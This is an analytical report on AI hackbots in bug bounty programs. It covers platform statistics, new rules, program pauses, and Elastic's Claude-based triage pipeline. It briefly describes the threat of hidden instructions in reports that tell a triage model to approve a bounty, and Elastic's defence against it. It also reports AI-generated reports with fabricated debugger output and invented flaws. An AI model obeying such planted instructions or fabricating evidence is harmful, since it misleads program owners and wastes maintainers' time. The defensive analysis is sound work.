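Aikido paid for the study. It had no part in collecting or presenting the results, but it had a say in the study's constraints and could decide whether Doyensec published all or only part of it. A result in XBOW's favour might therefore have received less publicity. Aikido's summary also differs from the study. Aikido wrote that XBOW tests without the source code, but Doyensec had uploaded it. It also reported that the products shared three findings across both applications, but Doyensec had matched seven.

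Other vendors soon ran their own products on the same version of Fider. Hacktron reported 31 confirmed findings in 27 minutes, at an estimated cost of $350. Strobes' *Autonomous Pentesting Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) reported 45, with no false positives, for about $1,100. Both companies judged their own findings, knew which scores they had to beat, and could choose whether to publish. Totals also depend on whether a vendor counts one mistake in seven places as one finding or seven. The reruns are better evidence about price, and they suggest that running a search of a small application costs far less than $4,000.

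### Why private tests leave less evidence

When XBOW reported flaws through HackerOne, program owners judged each report, and outsiders could compare the outcomes with the company's claims. In a private test, only the vendor and the customer see the results. The customer has little reason to publish flaws in its own site, and the vendor can choose which customers to quote. The only customer in Invicti's launch announcement is an unnamed "security leader" at an unnamed software company, who gives no numbers.

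HackerOne reports that human testers found three SQL injection flaws at a British insurer, and that agents then searched the whole environment for the same kind of flaw and found 13 more. The agents also noticed that one of the repairs was incomplete. HackerOne presents this as four times the findings for the same budget. But the human testers had already shown which kind of flaw to look for, and that kind of hint helped agents a lot in BountyBench. The case is good evidence that agents can search thoroughly for more examples of a known problem, but it doesn't show what they would have found on their own.

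Doyensec could publish its comparison because it tested open-source software, though it withheld details of flaws that the maintainers hadn't fixed. Those two tests are better evidence about XBOW's commercial service than its HackerOne record, which came from an earlier version of the system working on live sites without source code.

Bugcrowd may be able to count flaws that its AI agents miss, which neither bounty records nor Doyensec's study could do. According to MSSP Alert, Bugcrowd's agents and human researchers work on the same platform, so the company can compare the agents' findings with flaws that people discover later. If Pathseeker tested a site and researchers then found ten flaws that had been there during the test, Bugcrowd would know that the agents had missed at least ten. Such figures would be especially useful if Bugcrowd published them for all customers, not just the successes.

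### Bounty platforms that compete with their hackers

HackerOne and Bugcrowd now sell agents that look for the same flaws as the people who submit reports to the two companies. YesWeHack, a European bounty platform, launched its own agentic test in June 2026.

HackerOne's launch led some researchers to ask whether it had trained its agents on their reports. Kara Sprague, its chief executive, replied that HackerOne doesn't train generative models on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, and doesn't let third parties do so, according to SC Media. According to HackerOne's documentation, its testing agents can't access past bounty reports unless a customer supplies one, for example to check a fix. Bugcrowd makes the same promise about training and says that its own staff wrote Pathseeker's skills.

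These promises still allow the products to benefit from the hackers' work, because a company can learn a great deal from its hackers without training a model on their reports. HackerOne's sales page says its platform "learns from every engagement". The documentation describes a narrower process, in which earlier results guide later tests for the same customer and HackerOne's staff draw on experience, including its researchers' expertise, to improve their testing methods.

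Both platforms also argue that agents and people find different flaws. HackerOne tells bounty customers that its penetration test "does not replace bug bounty". Braden Russell, Bugcrowd's chief technology officer, said that researchers find business logic flaws and broken access controls "that automation and AI simply can't find". However, the bounty records of 2026 include broken access controls found by AI, and HackerOne lists them among the flaws that its agents test for.

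HackerOne's *Agentic Pentesting* makes a similar case against rival hackbots, claiming that 78% of submissions from AI tools are XSS. The page doesn't give the period or the number of reports the figure covers. The figure may be right for AI tools as a whole, but it doesn't describe operators such as Shinobi, which reported very little XSS.

The platforms' argument is more convincing for business logic flaws, which were still uncommon in those records. But it offers little to hackers who earn their money from simpler bugs. If a customer's agents find and fix those bugs before the bounty program opens, the program will have fewer to pay for.

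## What platform-wide figures show about volume and validity

Operators such as XBOW and Shinobi choose which results to publish, but a bug bounty platform receives every report, including those from hunters who never publish anything. Platform totals can therefore show how the number of reports has changed. Their main weakness is that platforms rarely know which reports came from AI.

### Hackbots in HackerOne's 2025 figures

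HackerOne counted hackbots separately in 2025. Programs accepted 84,900 reports between July 2024 and June 2025, according to its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025). More than 560 of these, or about 0.7%, came from autonomous agents, HackerOne (2025) said in a press release. Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, adds that hackbots submitted more than 1,100 reports, so about half were valid.

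XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by June 24, 2025. If HackerOne counted XBOW as a hackbot, these figures mostly reflect one company's reports.

Williams says 78% of the valid hackbot findings were XSS, which leaves only about 120 for all other classes. Programs had accepted 433 of XBOW's reports by June. If the two counts cover the same reports, at least 310 of those 433, or more than 70%, were XSS. This estimate supports the critics who thought XBOW's record consisted mainly of flaws that software can easily confirm.

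HackerOne probably bases its sales-page claim that most submissions from AI tools are XSS on the same 78%. If so, it is applying a mid-2025 figure, dominated by one hackbot, to AI tools in general.

The press release's headline figure, a 210% rise in "AI vulnerability reports", refers to reports of flaws in AI products, whether or not AI found them. One such flaw is prompt injection, where an outsider's text overrides a model's instructions. People may have found most of the flaws without AI.

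### Trends by class of flaw

HackerOne also published the number of valid reports and the total rewards for each class. The last column below divides one by the other.

| Flaw | Valid reports, July 2024 to June 2025 | Change from the year before | Average reward per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSS | 13,197 | −14% | $635 |
| Improper access control | 8,787 | +18% | $1,001 |
| Misconfiguration | 6,105 | +29% | $445 |
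| IDOR | 6,016 | +29% | $1,265 |
| Business logic errors | 2,001 | +19% | $1,131 |
| SQL injection | 1,213 | −23% | $1,074 |

Hackbots had little to do with these changes. Valid XSS reports fell by about 2,100, even though hackbots submitted roughly 440 valid ones. IDOR reports rose by about 1,350, while hackbots submitted only about 120 valid reports in all classes other than XSS. Human hunters, many of them using AI as an assistant, were already moving toward access control. They had a financial reason to do so, since an IDOR earned twice as much as an XSS on average.

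The shift also began before hackbots. Over five years, reports of IDOR rose by 116% and improper access control by 66%, while XSS reports rose by only 10%. HackerOne thinks researchers and triage staff now classify access-control flaws more precisely, which may explain part of the recent change.

The agents of 2026 leaned much further toward access control flaws. Broken access control made up 39% of the findings that Thacker and JD described, while improper access control and IDOR together made up 17% of the platform's valid reports in 2025.

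HackerOne's figures for 2026 are less detailed. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz that 72% of surveyed researchers named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. That figure is not a count of reports, and the category started small, at about 2% of valid reports in 2025.

### More real bugs and more noise

In April 2026, HackerOne announced that submissions had grown 76% in a year and reached a record in March. About 25% were "confirmed exploitable", a share the company said had held steady. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague describes the steady figure as the share of reports that become valid findings.

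The share of high and critical flaws also rose, to 32% from the usual 26–28%. These percentages probably refer only to valid reports, because the earlier range matches the 2025 report, in which 28% of valid reports were high or critical.

For a program that used to receive 100 reports, these averages would mean the following:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100 | 176 |
| Valid (25%) | 25 | 44 |
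| High or critical (27%, then 32% of valid reports) | 7 | 14 |
| Not valid | 75 | 132 |

The program receives 19 more valid bug reports and twice as many serious ones, but also 57 more invalid reports. A security chief who praises AI hunters and an engineer who complains about them may both be describing this program accurately.

Elastic, a software company with a HackerOne program, says a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At that rate, the 57 extra invalid reports take 28 to 57 hours to review. The review time per valid report hasn't changed, since three invalid reports still arrive for every valid one, but a team with time for 100 reports can't review all 176.

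### Did validity really hold steady?

HackerOne's annual total casts some doubt on the steady 25%. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports from July 2025 to June 2026, 9% more than the year before. Growth the previous year was 7%, so the surge barely shows in the number of valid reports.

One reason is that most of the year came before the surge. Suppose valid reports matched the previous year's level through January, then ran 76% higher from February to June because submissions rose by that much and the share that were valid stayed the same. The annual total would have risen by about 32%, to nearly 112,000. Valid reports in those five months would have needed to be only about 21% higher to produce the actual total.

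If submissions rose by 76% and valid reports by 21%, the table would have 30 valid reports instead of 44, and the validity rate would fall from 25% to 17%. Sprague told Zorz that bounty payments rose 26% in the first half of 2026, which also suggests that valid reports grew much more slowly than submissions.

Both checks probably understate the number of real bugs. A report still waiting for a decision in June wouldn't appear in the total, and payment often comes even later. Some valid reports also went to unpaid VDPs. The number of real bugs almost certainly rose, but there is only weak evidence that it rose as fast as submissions.

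Lee, HackerOne's vice president of operations, reports that third-quarter submissions were 130% higher than a year earlier and 22% higher than in the second quarter. October's total was just below September's record. Lee says the ratio of signal to noise is "improving" but gives no figure. By then HackerOne had begun to require proof of identity from bounty hunters, which may have kept out some of the worst reports.

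Valid reports make sites safer only when companies fix the flaws they describe. HackerOne's backlog of valid, unresolved reports grew 131% from 2024 to 2026, even though the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62. Such averages normally cover only resolved reports, so they can fall while companies leave difficult ones open.

### Bugcrowd, Intigriti and YesWeHack

Bugcrowd fared much worse. In March 2026, it said its queues had grown more than 334% in three weeks. Most of the new reports were false positives or low-quality AI output, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

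Some of these reports may not have come from bug hunting. Bugcrowd traced a number of accounts to security firms that seemed to be using its triage staff to train their AI systems. A firm would send thin reports from several accounts and treat each verdict as feedback on what counts as a valid flaw. Bugcrowd also blamed novices who didn't check their agents' claims and, to a lesser extent, automated systems that submit reports in bulk. A few security firms could add many reports without any change in how most hunters work, so the 334% figure is poor evidence about AI's general accuracy.

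Jenkins (2026), in *Common AI misconceptions debugged!*, says submissions to Intigriti rose 328% from 2022 to 2025, which averages 62% a year. He also says validity dipped in 2024 but has been steady since early 2025, though he doesn't publish the rate.

That steadiness is surprising given his other figures. New researchers typically have only about 15% of their reports accepted, and since the start of 2025 they have grown to submit as many reports as established researchers. This should lower the overall validity rate. If established researchers had a validity rate of 35%, for example, and newcomers went from 30% to 50% of submissions, the overall rate would fall from 29% to 25%. For the rate to have stayed level, either established researchers must have become more accurate or newcomers must now do better than 15%.

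YesWeHack's *They said AI would kill Bug Bounty. The data says otherwise* (2026) makes the most optimistic claim, that hunters find more dangerous flaws as their AI tools improve. Its evidence is a graph without numbers that shows valid high- and critical-severity findings alongside the release dates of major models. AI companies release models so often that almost any increase in findings would follow a release.

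YesWeHack (2026) rated 43% of its 2025 reports high or critical, compared with 28% of valid reports at HackerOne. The gap could come from different customers, different rating habits or the inclusion of invalid reports, so it doesn't show that YesWeHack's hunters are better. Changes within one platform are safer to interpret than differences between platforms, and YesWeHack's report at least provides a starting point for tracking them.

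Platform averages also hide large differences between programs. Lee says the surge affected public programs more than private ones because anyone can submit to them. Public programs were already busier. On YesWeHack in 2025, they made up 9% of programs but received 35% of reports, or about five times as many reports per program as private ones.

### Why platforms point to February 2026

In HackerOne's timeline, Lee calls January 2026 the "human-only submission era" and dates the start of AI-driven volume to February, when companies released more advanced models and tools. Intigriti's submissions peaked that month, and Bugcrowd's queues swelled in March.

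The timing is good evidence for a common cause. Better AI tools would be likely to raise volume on several competing platforms within weeks of each other. A platform's volume can also rise because it has signed up customers or because programs have widened their scope. HackerOne, for example, says the number of programs that accept reports on AI products doubled in two years. But such changes usually build up gradually and are unlikely to affect several platforms at nearly the same time. Thacker and JD's timing also fits, since the five months of hunting they reported in July must have started around February.

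The rise in reports seems to have begun in autumn 2025 and accelerated sharply in February, which makes a clear line between January and February harder to defend. XBOW sent HackerOne about 1,000 reports in 2025, and two-thirds of the researchers HackerOne surveyed that year already used AI or automation. Intigriti saw a jump in first-time submitters from September 2025. Node.js received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than its security team could handle.

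The best data on AI use come from a smaller program run by Wordfence, a security company that pays for reports of flaws in WordPress software. In late November 2025, it began asking researchers whether they had used AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that 16% said yes in the first full week and about 66% by April. The answers are self-reported, but researchers had little reason to lie because Wordfence pays the same either way.

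Wordfence's report volume grew by 453% from October to April. For every 100 reports it received in October, it received 553 in April, about 365 made with AI and 188 without. Even if nobody used AI in October, the number of reports made without it nearly doubled. Some researchers may have used AI without saying so, or other causes may have brought in more hunters. AI therefore explains most of Wordfence's growth, but perhaps not all of it. Wordfence published no monthly figures, so its data can't show whether volume changed unusually in February.

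Large platforms haven't published comparable figures, and Jenkins concedes that submission data alone can't prove AI caused the rise. Even if AI did, the timing can't show how much of the rise came from stronger models rather than easier tools or hunters copying one another's methods.

HackerOne benefits commercially from claiming both that report volume rose and that the validity rate held steady. It published the 76% figure in a press release for h1 Validation, a service that checks whether reported flaws are exploitable. A surge in reports helps sell that service, and a steady validity rate reassures customers that bounties are still worth paying for. Elastic and several open-source projects independently saw volume rise in their own programs, but outsiders have much less evidence to check the validity rate.

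### Live websites and open-source code

Much of the surge may have little to do with websites. Lee says submission rates rose even more in programs that accept reports on open-source code, partly because many researchers run similar AI scanners on the same files. HackerOne's 2026 report says reports of source-code vulnerabilities tripled in a year, while the total number of valid reports grew by only 9%.

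Shared code also produces duplicates quickly. Suppose a library has ten flaws that current tools can find, and 20 people each find and report five of them. The maintainers receive 100 correct reports, but at least 90 are duplicates. If duplicates don't count as valid, the validity rate is at most 10%.

HackerOne doesn't specify how it counts duplicates in its 25% figure. If they count toward the total but not as valid, as on its older dashboard, the rate could stay steady even as accuracy improved, because duplicates of real flaws could replace reports of invented ones. Many of the 132 invalid reports in the earlier example would then describe real bugs, though they would still take up the program's time.

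Something similar happened at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate of earlier years. Between 15% and 16% were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and more of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Stenberg thinks almost every report now involves AI, partly because duplicate reports match in more detail than he would expect from human authors.

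Besides better models, curl's improvement may be due to the project's decision to stop paying bounties on February 1, which may have driven away people who sent careless reports in the hope of money. But the number of reports doubled, so payment can't have been the main attraction. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, though he calls his poll unscientific.

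In the second quarter of 2026, 39% of FireCompass's HackerOne reports were duplicates, so overlap is already a problem among tools that hunt on live websites too. These tools should still overlap less than scanners that read the same files, because their findings depend on which pages they discover, which accounts they can open and how long they stay logged in.

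## How platforms and program owners responded

AI has made vulnerability reports much easier to write, but someone still has to check them. Platforms at first allowed hackbots under human supervision. When the number of reports surged in 2026, platforms also limited who could submit reports and how many they could submit. Some program owners responded by automating their own checks, ending payments for reports, or closing their programs.

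### HackerOne's rules for hackbots

HackerOne formally allowed hackbots in February 2025, four months before XBOW topped its US leaderboard. Prins announced four principles. A hackbot must follow HackerOne's rules and those of each program. A human expert must investigate and confirm every finding before submitting it. The operator is responsible for whatever the hackbot does, and earns the same bounty as someone who finds the flaw by hand.

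The announcement said hackbots must not operate fully autonomously "yet". HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* now has the same rule without the "yet", even though the agents have become much better. The rule also slows operators down, as it did FireCompass.

In mid-2025, HackerOne advised program owners to reconsider bans on "automated testing" and to judge AI by the quality of its reports, as they would a person. The security case for this is strong, because a flaw is equally dangerous whoever finds it, and criminals with AI tools won't obey a ban.

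Program owners have reasons to care how a vulnerability was found. An agent can send far more traffic than a person, and XBOW's agent made a test copy of Fider send thousands of emails. Someone also has to read each report before the owner can judge its quality. HackerOne, which sells validation tools, offered better ones as its answer to this second problem.

Few programs have openly invited automation. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an AI testing tool, searched the policies of 590 HackerOne programs for words such as "scanner" and "automated". It found that 131 programs (22%) banned automation, 198 (34%) discouraged or limited it, 259 (44%) didn't mention it, and two explicitly allowed it.

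A keyword search can misclassify a policy, and owners probably wrote many of these bans with conventional scanners in mind. pwnkit also argues that a policy's silence isn't permission. HackerOne's code is less strict, since it encourages responsible use of AI and requires operators to obey each program's limits. The bans still exclude rule-following hackbots from more than a fifth of the programs.

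### Companies and individuals

After XBOW's rise, hackers complained that they were competing with a funded company. HackerOne responded by ranking individuals and "collectives" separately. In HackerOne's interview about the change, Prins said that individuals, groups and sophisticated bots all contribute but work in fundamentally different ways.

Separate rankings give individuals more recognition but don't protect their income. If a company's hackbot reports a flaw first, the individual's report usually counts as a duplicate and earns no bounty. A company can also run many agents at once and accept a loss, as XBOW did. Program owners have little reason to mind, because they learn of the flaw sooner. But if individuals give up, the programs could lose people who would have found flaws that agents miss.

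HackerOne distinguished companies from individuals more precisely in *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), which took effect on May 11. Companies must identify themselves, and so must anyone who hunts on a company's behalf or is paid by a third party to take part. The terms exempt individuals who collaborate with each other and those who use a company only to receive their bounties. The distinction depends on who is behind the account, regardless of whether they use AI, so two independent hackers with a hackbot, such as Thacker and JD, would seem to count as individuals, while a company's employee who hunts by hand would not.

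The owner of a commercial account must prove their identity every year, and the company's staff can't use other accounts to send extra reports to the same program. The terms also forbid companies from training models on material from the platform, which would cover the practice Bugcrowd described of firms training their AI on triage decisions.

Two other clauses could affect hackbot companies. One bars them from putting confidential information from the platform, including login details, into outside AI tools without permission. A company whose agent uses an OpenAI or Anthropic model might therefore need permission before giving the agent a test account supplied by a program. The other clause requires written approval to use HackerOne's name in press releases or investor communications, so a company would now need approval for an announcement like XBOW's in June 2025.

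### Identity checks, penalties and limits

HackerOne revised its code of conduct in spring 2026. It closes reports as not applicable if they are speculative, can't be reproduced or lack a working demonstration. Repeatedly exaggerating a flaw's severity is now an offence in itself.

HackerOne's default penalties are harsher for sending many poor or unverified reports than for unsafe testing or disrupting a service. The penalty for poor or unverified reports starts with a final warning, followed by a 12-month ban and then a permanent one. For unsafe testing or disruption, the first offence brings only advice, and the permanent ban comes at the sixth. HackerOne can impose harsher penalties in serious cases.

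Bugcrowd introduced similar rules in two stages, starting with penalties in March 2026.

| Measure | HackerOne | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | An expert must investigate and confirm a hackbot's findings | The researcher is responsible for accuracy and must pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots, for every submission |
| Proof of identity | Required for paid programs | Required for bounty programs that Bugcrowd manages |
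| Many poor reports | Final warning, then a 12-month ban, then a permanent ban | Review after 10 invalid reports in a row, with a possible 30-day suspension; permanent ban for "submission farming" |
| Limits on volume | Public programs can control submission thresholds and volume | Accounts with poor records can have only a limited number of reports open at once |

The CAPTCHA makes it harder to submit reports entirely by machine, but passing it doesn't show that a person understood or checked the report. HackerOne's requirement is stricter as written but harder to enforce, because HackerOne can't watch an operator review a finding.

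Bugcrowd also bans using automation to "squat" on common types of flaw when a program opens. A squatter quickly reports a likely flaw without demonstrating any impact, hoping to be first in line for the bounty. This rule addresses the hackers' complaint more directly than a separate leaderboard does because it removes one unfair advantage of speed, though a company that quickly finds and proves a real flaw still gets the bounty.

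A researcher acting in good faith can submit ten invalid reports in a row. At Intigriti, programs accept about 15% of new researchers' reports. If a beginner on Bugcrowd had the same acceptance rate, all reports that weren't accepted were invalid, and each result was independent, the chance that the first ten would all be invalid would be 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Bugcrowd's rule allows for this by requiring a review first and suspending only people who submitted AI or automated output without checking it properly.

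Identity checks make it harder to return under a new name after a ban or to spread poor reports over several accounts, but they don't make reports more accurate. Both platforms exempt vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs) from the checks, which Bugcrowd presents as a way for new hackers to build a record. The exemption may also push careless reporters toward organisations that don't pay for reports.

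### Favouring hunters with a good record

In mid-2025, HackerOne urged program owners to judge each report on its merits. A year later, it was also considering the reporter's record. Its chief executive explains in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026) that triage now puts researchers with a record of valid, original findings first, so other people's reports wait longer.

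Prioritizing reports by the hunter's record is a reasonable way to use limited staff, since the record is available before anyone reads the report. But the bounty goes to whoever is first, and a long wait delays payment and feedback. Sprague concedes that the system is fair only if newcomers can rise quickly and recover from an unfair decision.

Node.js first required researchers to have a Signal of at least 1 on HackerOne. Since February 19, 2026, new researchers without a Signal can't report to it through HackerOne and have to contact its security staff through a chat channel instead. They can earn a Signal in other programs, most easily in a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), but hackbots also look for easy flaws there.

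### curl and Google stopped accepting some reports

The two best-known decisions to stop paying bounties or close a program involved source code, not websites. Careless use of chatbots seems to have been a bigger problem than agents with working validators.

In May 2025, curl received a typical careless report. According to LWN, a Linux news site, the report described a new attack on curl and included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting running programs. The attack relied on a function that didn't exist, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on the report. He estimated that in earlier years about one in six reports described a real vulnerability.

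curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the code-hosting service. The number of reports fell substantially, Stenberg writes in *curl security moves again* (2026). But GitHub had no way to publish invalid reports or label them as AI slop, and it sent the full text of confidential reports by email. curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without bounties.

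Stenberg wrote that by April the volume of reports was double the 2025 level and the share that were valid had returned to 15–16%. Payments ended at the same time as the move away from HackerOne, so either change could have caused the initial drop. The later rise suggests that the platform affected the number of reports more than the money did. Reports on HackerOne still earn reputation, which may be enough reason for some people to send them.

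Even accurate vulnerability reports take time to handle, and curl stopped accepting reports for all of July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg says the maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to features and code they had neglected. No emergency arose, and no existing customers told him of any harm. He doesn't yet know whether attackers benefited from the pause, but he would be surprised if they did. He expected a rush of saved-up reports, many of them duplicates, when curl reopened in August.

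Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub, according to Stenberg's blog. Only reports of high and critical flaws stay private on HackerOne. Hunters can see whether someone has already reported a minor flaw, which should reduce duplicates, but attackers can also see the flaw before curl releases a fix.

Google made a similar decision on October 1, 2026, when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty program, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google said the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The program still accepts reports about the software supply chain, and Google directs other findings to its remaining programs. As of early December,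 Google doesn't appear to have resumed accepting product vulnerability reports through the program, but it has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Google had first tried stricter rules in March, when it began requiring stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain flaws in less important projects, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Some reports at the time contained made-up explanations of how an attack would work. Others identified real coding mistakes in parts of a program that an attacker couldn't reach.

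A model that only reads code can easily make the second kind of error. An agent that attacks a running website has to reach the flaw to trigger it, so a good validator would reject most such mistakes. Google's experience also supports this. Keverenge reports that Google's PageBreak agent found more than 500 XSS flaws in the company's web applications. The comparison with outsiders' reports isn't entirely fair, because Google's engineers direct PageBreak and can check its results on their own systems.

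### What owners of web programs experienced

In May 2026, GitHub, one of the largest websites for software developers, said its bug bounty program was seeing a sharp increase in submissions without a working demonstration, in attacks that wouldn't work, and in findings that its published rules already exclude. It said researchers could use AI as long as they checked the results.

Many reports that GitHub rejects accurately describe what happens but wrongly call it a vulnerability. For example, a hunter may show that malicious code runs after a user downloads a project and chooses to trust it. GitHub considers that choice the user's responsibility. A hackbot with a perfect validator could still send this report, because the code does run.

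GitHub now requires proof of a concrete security impact. It also gives branded merchandise instead of money for reports that lead to a small improvement but reveal no significant risk. This makes mass reporting of minor issues less profitable without banning any tool.

In *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the security company Sophos says its engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce and fix a vividly described flaw, then discovered that the reporter or their AI had made everything up. Low success rates weren't new to Sophos, which has paid for 1,343 (19%) of the 7,091 submissions it has received since opening its public program in 2017.

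Sophos nevertheless expects programs to struggle more with a growing number of real findings than with poor reports. Bugcrowd's Michael Skelton told Sophos that hackers now find one way around a permission check and use AI to look for the same weakness across an organisation's sites. Access-control flaws that once took years to emerge can surface within hours or days. Skelton gives no counts, but his account fits the many access-control flaws that hackbot operators reported in 2026.

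Sophos would like stronger proof from researchers, but bounty programs have traditionally told hunters to stop once they have some evidence of a flaw, so that they don't reach customers' data. Proving the full impact requires going further. Sophos suggests giving trusted researchers a controlled way to do this. That would be especially useful for hackbots, which might cause serious harm if told to demonstrate it.

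It also suggests planting fake vulnerabilities that look plausible but that careful research would rule out. Anyone who reports one probably hasn't checked their work. This is the reverse of XBOW's canaries, which catch real flaws.

Other web programs have closed. Superthread closed its program and Winston AI temporarily closed its public one, according to Gabriel Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, written for the data-analysis company Splunk. Nitu attributes such changes to large numbers of weak or automated reports. Closing a program can be sensible for a small company, whose engineers may otherwise spend more time reading reports than fixing flaws. But honest hunters then lose a reason to look for flaws and perhaps a safe way to report them.

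### Elastic's triage pipeline

Elastic, which makes the search database Elasticsearch, received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. At 30 to 60 minutes per report, reviewing them all would take a senior engineer roughly 700 to 1,400 hours, while a full-time employee works about 1,000 hours in six months.

Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes the AI system that now does much of this work. Suppose a hackbot reports an SSRF in Elasticsearch. It entered the address of its own server as a place to store backups, and Elasticsearch contacted that server. The report would go through these steps:

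1. HackerOne's AI screens the report. Elastic's system receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI sends on for validation.
2. Anthropic's Claude summarises the claim and compares it with rules that Elastic's staff wrote. Elasticsearch is supposed to contact backup servers, so this is a flaw only if the request got around a list of permitted addresses or came from a user who shouldn't have been able to make it.
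3. Claude considers who could realistically carry out the attack and what access they already have. If only an administrator can do it, the attack may gain them nothing.
4. It checks that Elastic still supports the affected version, rates the severity and decides whether the system can test the claim. It then makes a recommendation and looks for mistakes in its own reasoning.
5. A separate Claude reviewer assesses the original report before it sees the first analysis. If the two fundamentally disagree, the report goes straight to an engineer.
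6. If the analysis recommends a test, the system installs a fresh copy of the software on a temporary machine and follows the hunter's instructions. The machine shuts down after 30 minutes.
7. An engineer reads the results and decides what to do.

The second and third steps supply what the hackbot's validator lacks, which is knowledge of what the software is meant to do.

Step five includes an independent review because models tend to treat the text they are given as correct. In early versions, more than 30% of the analyses repeated the hunter's wording without verification. The reviewer now catches errors, such as inflated severity ratings, in about 15% of cases.

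A report can also contain hidden instructions to the model, for example to approve a bounty. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on the system, so the model can't send messages or approve anything itself. Its output goes to ordinary software, which posts it as a comment that only Elastic's team can see.

### How good is 85% agreement?

Elastic tested the system on 764 old reports, and the system's decision matched the human one 85% of the time. Most reports are invalid, so a system can match most human decisions by rejecting nearly everything.

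Elastic doesn't say how many real reports the system would have rejected. Its results on an earlier sample of 300 reports give some idea. After five rounds of changes, the system agreed with people on 84% of that sample, and 68% of the reports it accepted were ones that people had accepted. If a quarter of the reports were real, as on HackerOne overall, 100 reports would have divided like this:

| | Real | Not real |
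|---|---|---|
| System accepts | 17 | 8 |
| System rejects | 8 | 67 |

The system would have missed 8 of the 25 real flaws, or 32%. Rejecting all 100 reports would have produced 75% agreement, the same as the system's score before those five rounds. Elastic chose the sample to represent different groups of reports and doesn't give the real share, so the true miss rate could be quite different.

A missed flaw does less harm here than in a fully automatic system, because an engineer still reads every result. Elastic says accuracy therefore affects efficiency and not safety. That is too optimistic, because an engineer who sees a detailed case for rejection may look less carefully, particularly if the system has been right many times before.

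A typical report costs about $2 to process, mostly for Claude. At that price, 1,390 reports would cost less than $3,000, not counting the engineers' time and the work of building the system. Elastic hasn't yet published results for new reports, which will be a better test than the old reports it used to improve the rules.

### Who makes the final decision

Elastic writes that it isn't comfortable with AI closing bounty reports by itself, "and neither should you be". HackerOne lets AI do this in clear-cut cases. Elastic also relies on HackerOne's AI to filter the reports that enter its system, so the AI may already have kept some real flaws from reaching Elastic's engineers.

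Lee says HackerOne expanded automatic closing in stages, and only after its agents had proved more accurate than the company's existing baseline. HackerOne hasn't published the error rates. Appeals to a human reviewer correct only the mistakes that hunters notice and challenge.

Splunk's approach falls between the two. Nitu built AI skills that investigate a report and post a verdict to Splunk's internal ticket without waiting for approval. A person can change the verdict, and people still decide on bounties and write to researchers. Triage used to take Nitu two or three hours per report, and in tests the skills were up to 20 times faster. At that speed, a report would still take six to nine minutes, plus the time to review the result.

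Splunk and Elastic guard against missed flaws differently. Elastic gives its model the historical acceptance rate for each class of flaw and instructs it to require more evidence where that rate is low. This is consistent with base rates, but it makes a real but unusual flaw in one of those classes easier to dismiss. Nitu requires positive proof to reject a report as well as to accept one. To call a report a duplicate, the skill must show that both flaws have the same cause and affect the same operation. If the evidence is incomplete, it gives no verdict.

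Nitu's method should miss fewer real flaws but leave more undecided reports for people to review. He declines to give an accuracy percentage without a proper test set, so his method's accuracy can't be compared with Elastic's. He says only that earlier kinds of mistake had disappeared by the end of two months of testing.

### Charging for each report

Ethereum's bounty program, which covers the software behind the cryptocurrency but not websites, requires hunters to permanently destroy, or "burn", some cryptocurrency before submitting a report. Ethereum neither receives the money nor refunds it, so it can't profit by rejecting reports.

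The fee works because careless reports rarely succeed. If a report has a probability p of earning a bounty B, and the fee is F, sending it is worthwhile on average only if

p × B > F, or p > F / B.

With a $2,000 bounty and a $20 fee, the chance of success has to exceed 1% for a report to be worth submitting. Someone who sends invented flaws with a 0.5% success rate would lose an average of $10 per report. A careful hunter with a 50% chance would expect to earn $980 per report instead of $1,000.

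The fee is less useful against mediocre reports. To deter people who succeed 5% of the time, Ethereum would have to charge more than $100 in this example, which could also keep out a beginner with little money. An honest hunter would also lose the fee on a duplicate report. A well-funded company could afford the fee more easily than an individual, so charging it wouldn't resolve the hackers' complaint about unequal competition. Ethereum hasn't published figures on whether the fee has reduced poor reports.

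### Which measures worked

HackerOne has the best evidence that a platform can keep up with the extra work. In October 2026 it triaged about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier, roughly matching the growth in submissions. It validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours that month. Lee attributes the gains to closing reports automatically and adding staff.

These figures measure speed, and HackerOne gives no comparable figures for mistakes. They also provide little information about people without a strong record, whose reports now wait longer. Sprague says the backlog of unresolved flaws has kept growing despite faster triage, even for critical flaws.

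There is less evidence for the other measures. HackerOne introduced identity checks during the third quarter, and volume still rose, though it might have risen more without them, and they may have improved quality. Bugcrowd hasn't published the effect of its bans, limits or CAPTCHA, and GitHub hasn't published results for its stricter standard. Google's stricter standard in March didn't prevent the pause in October.

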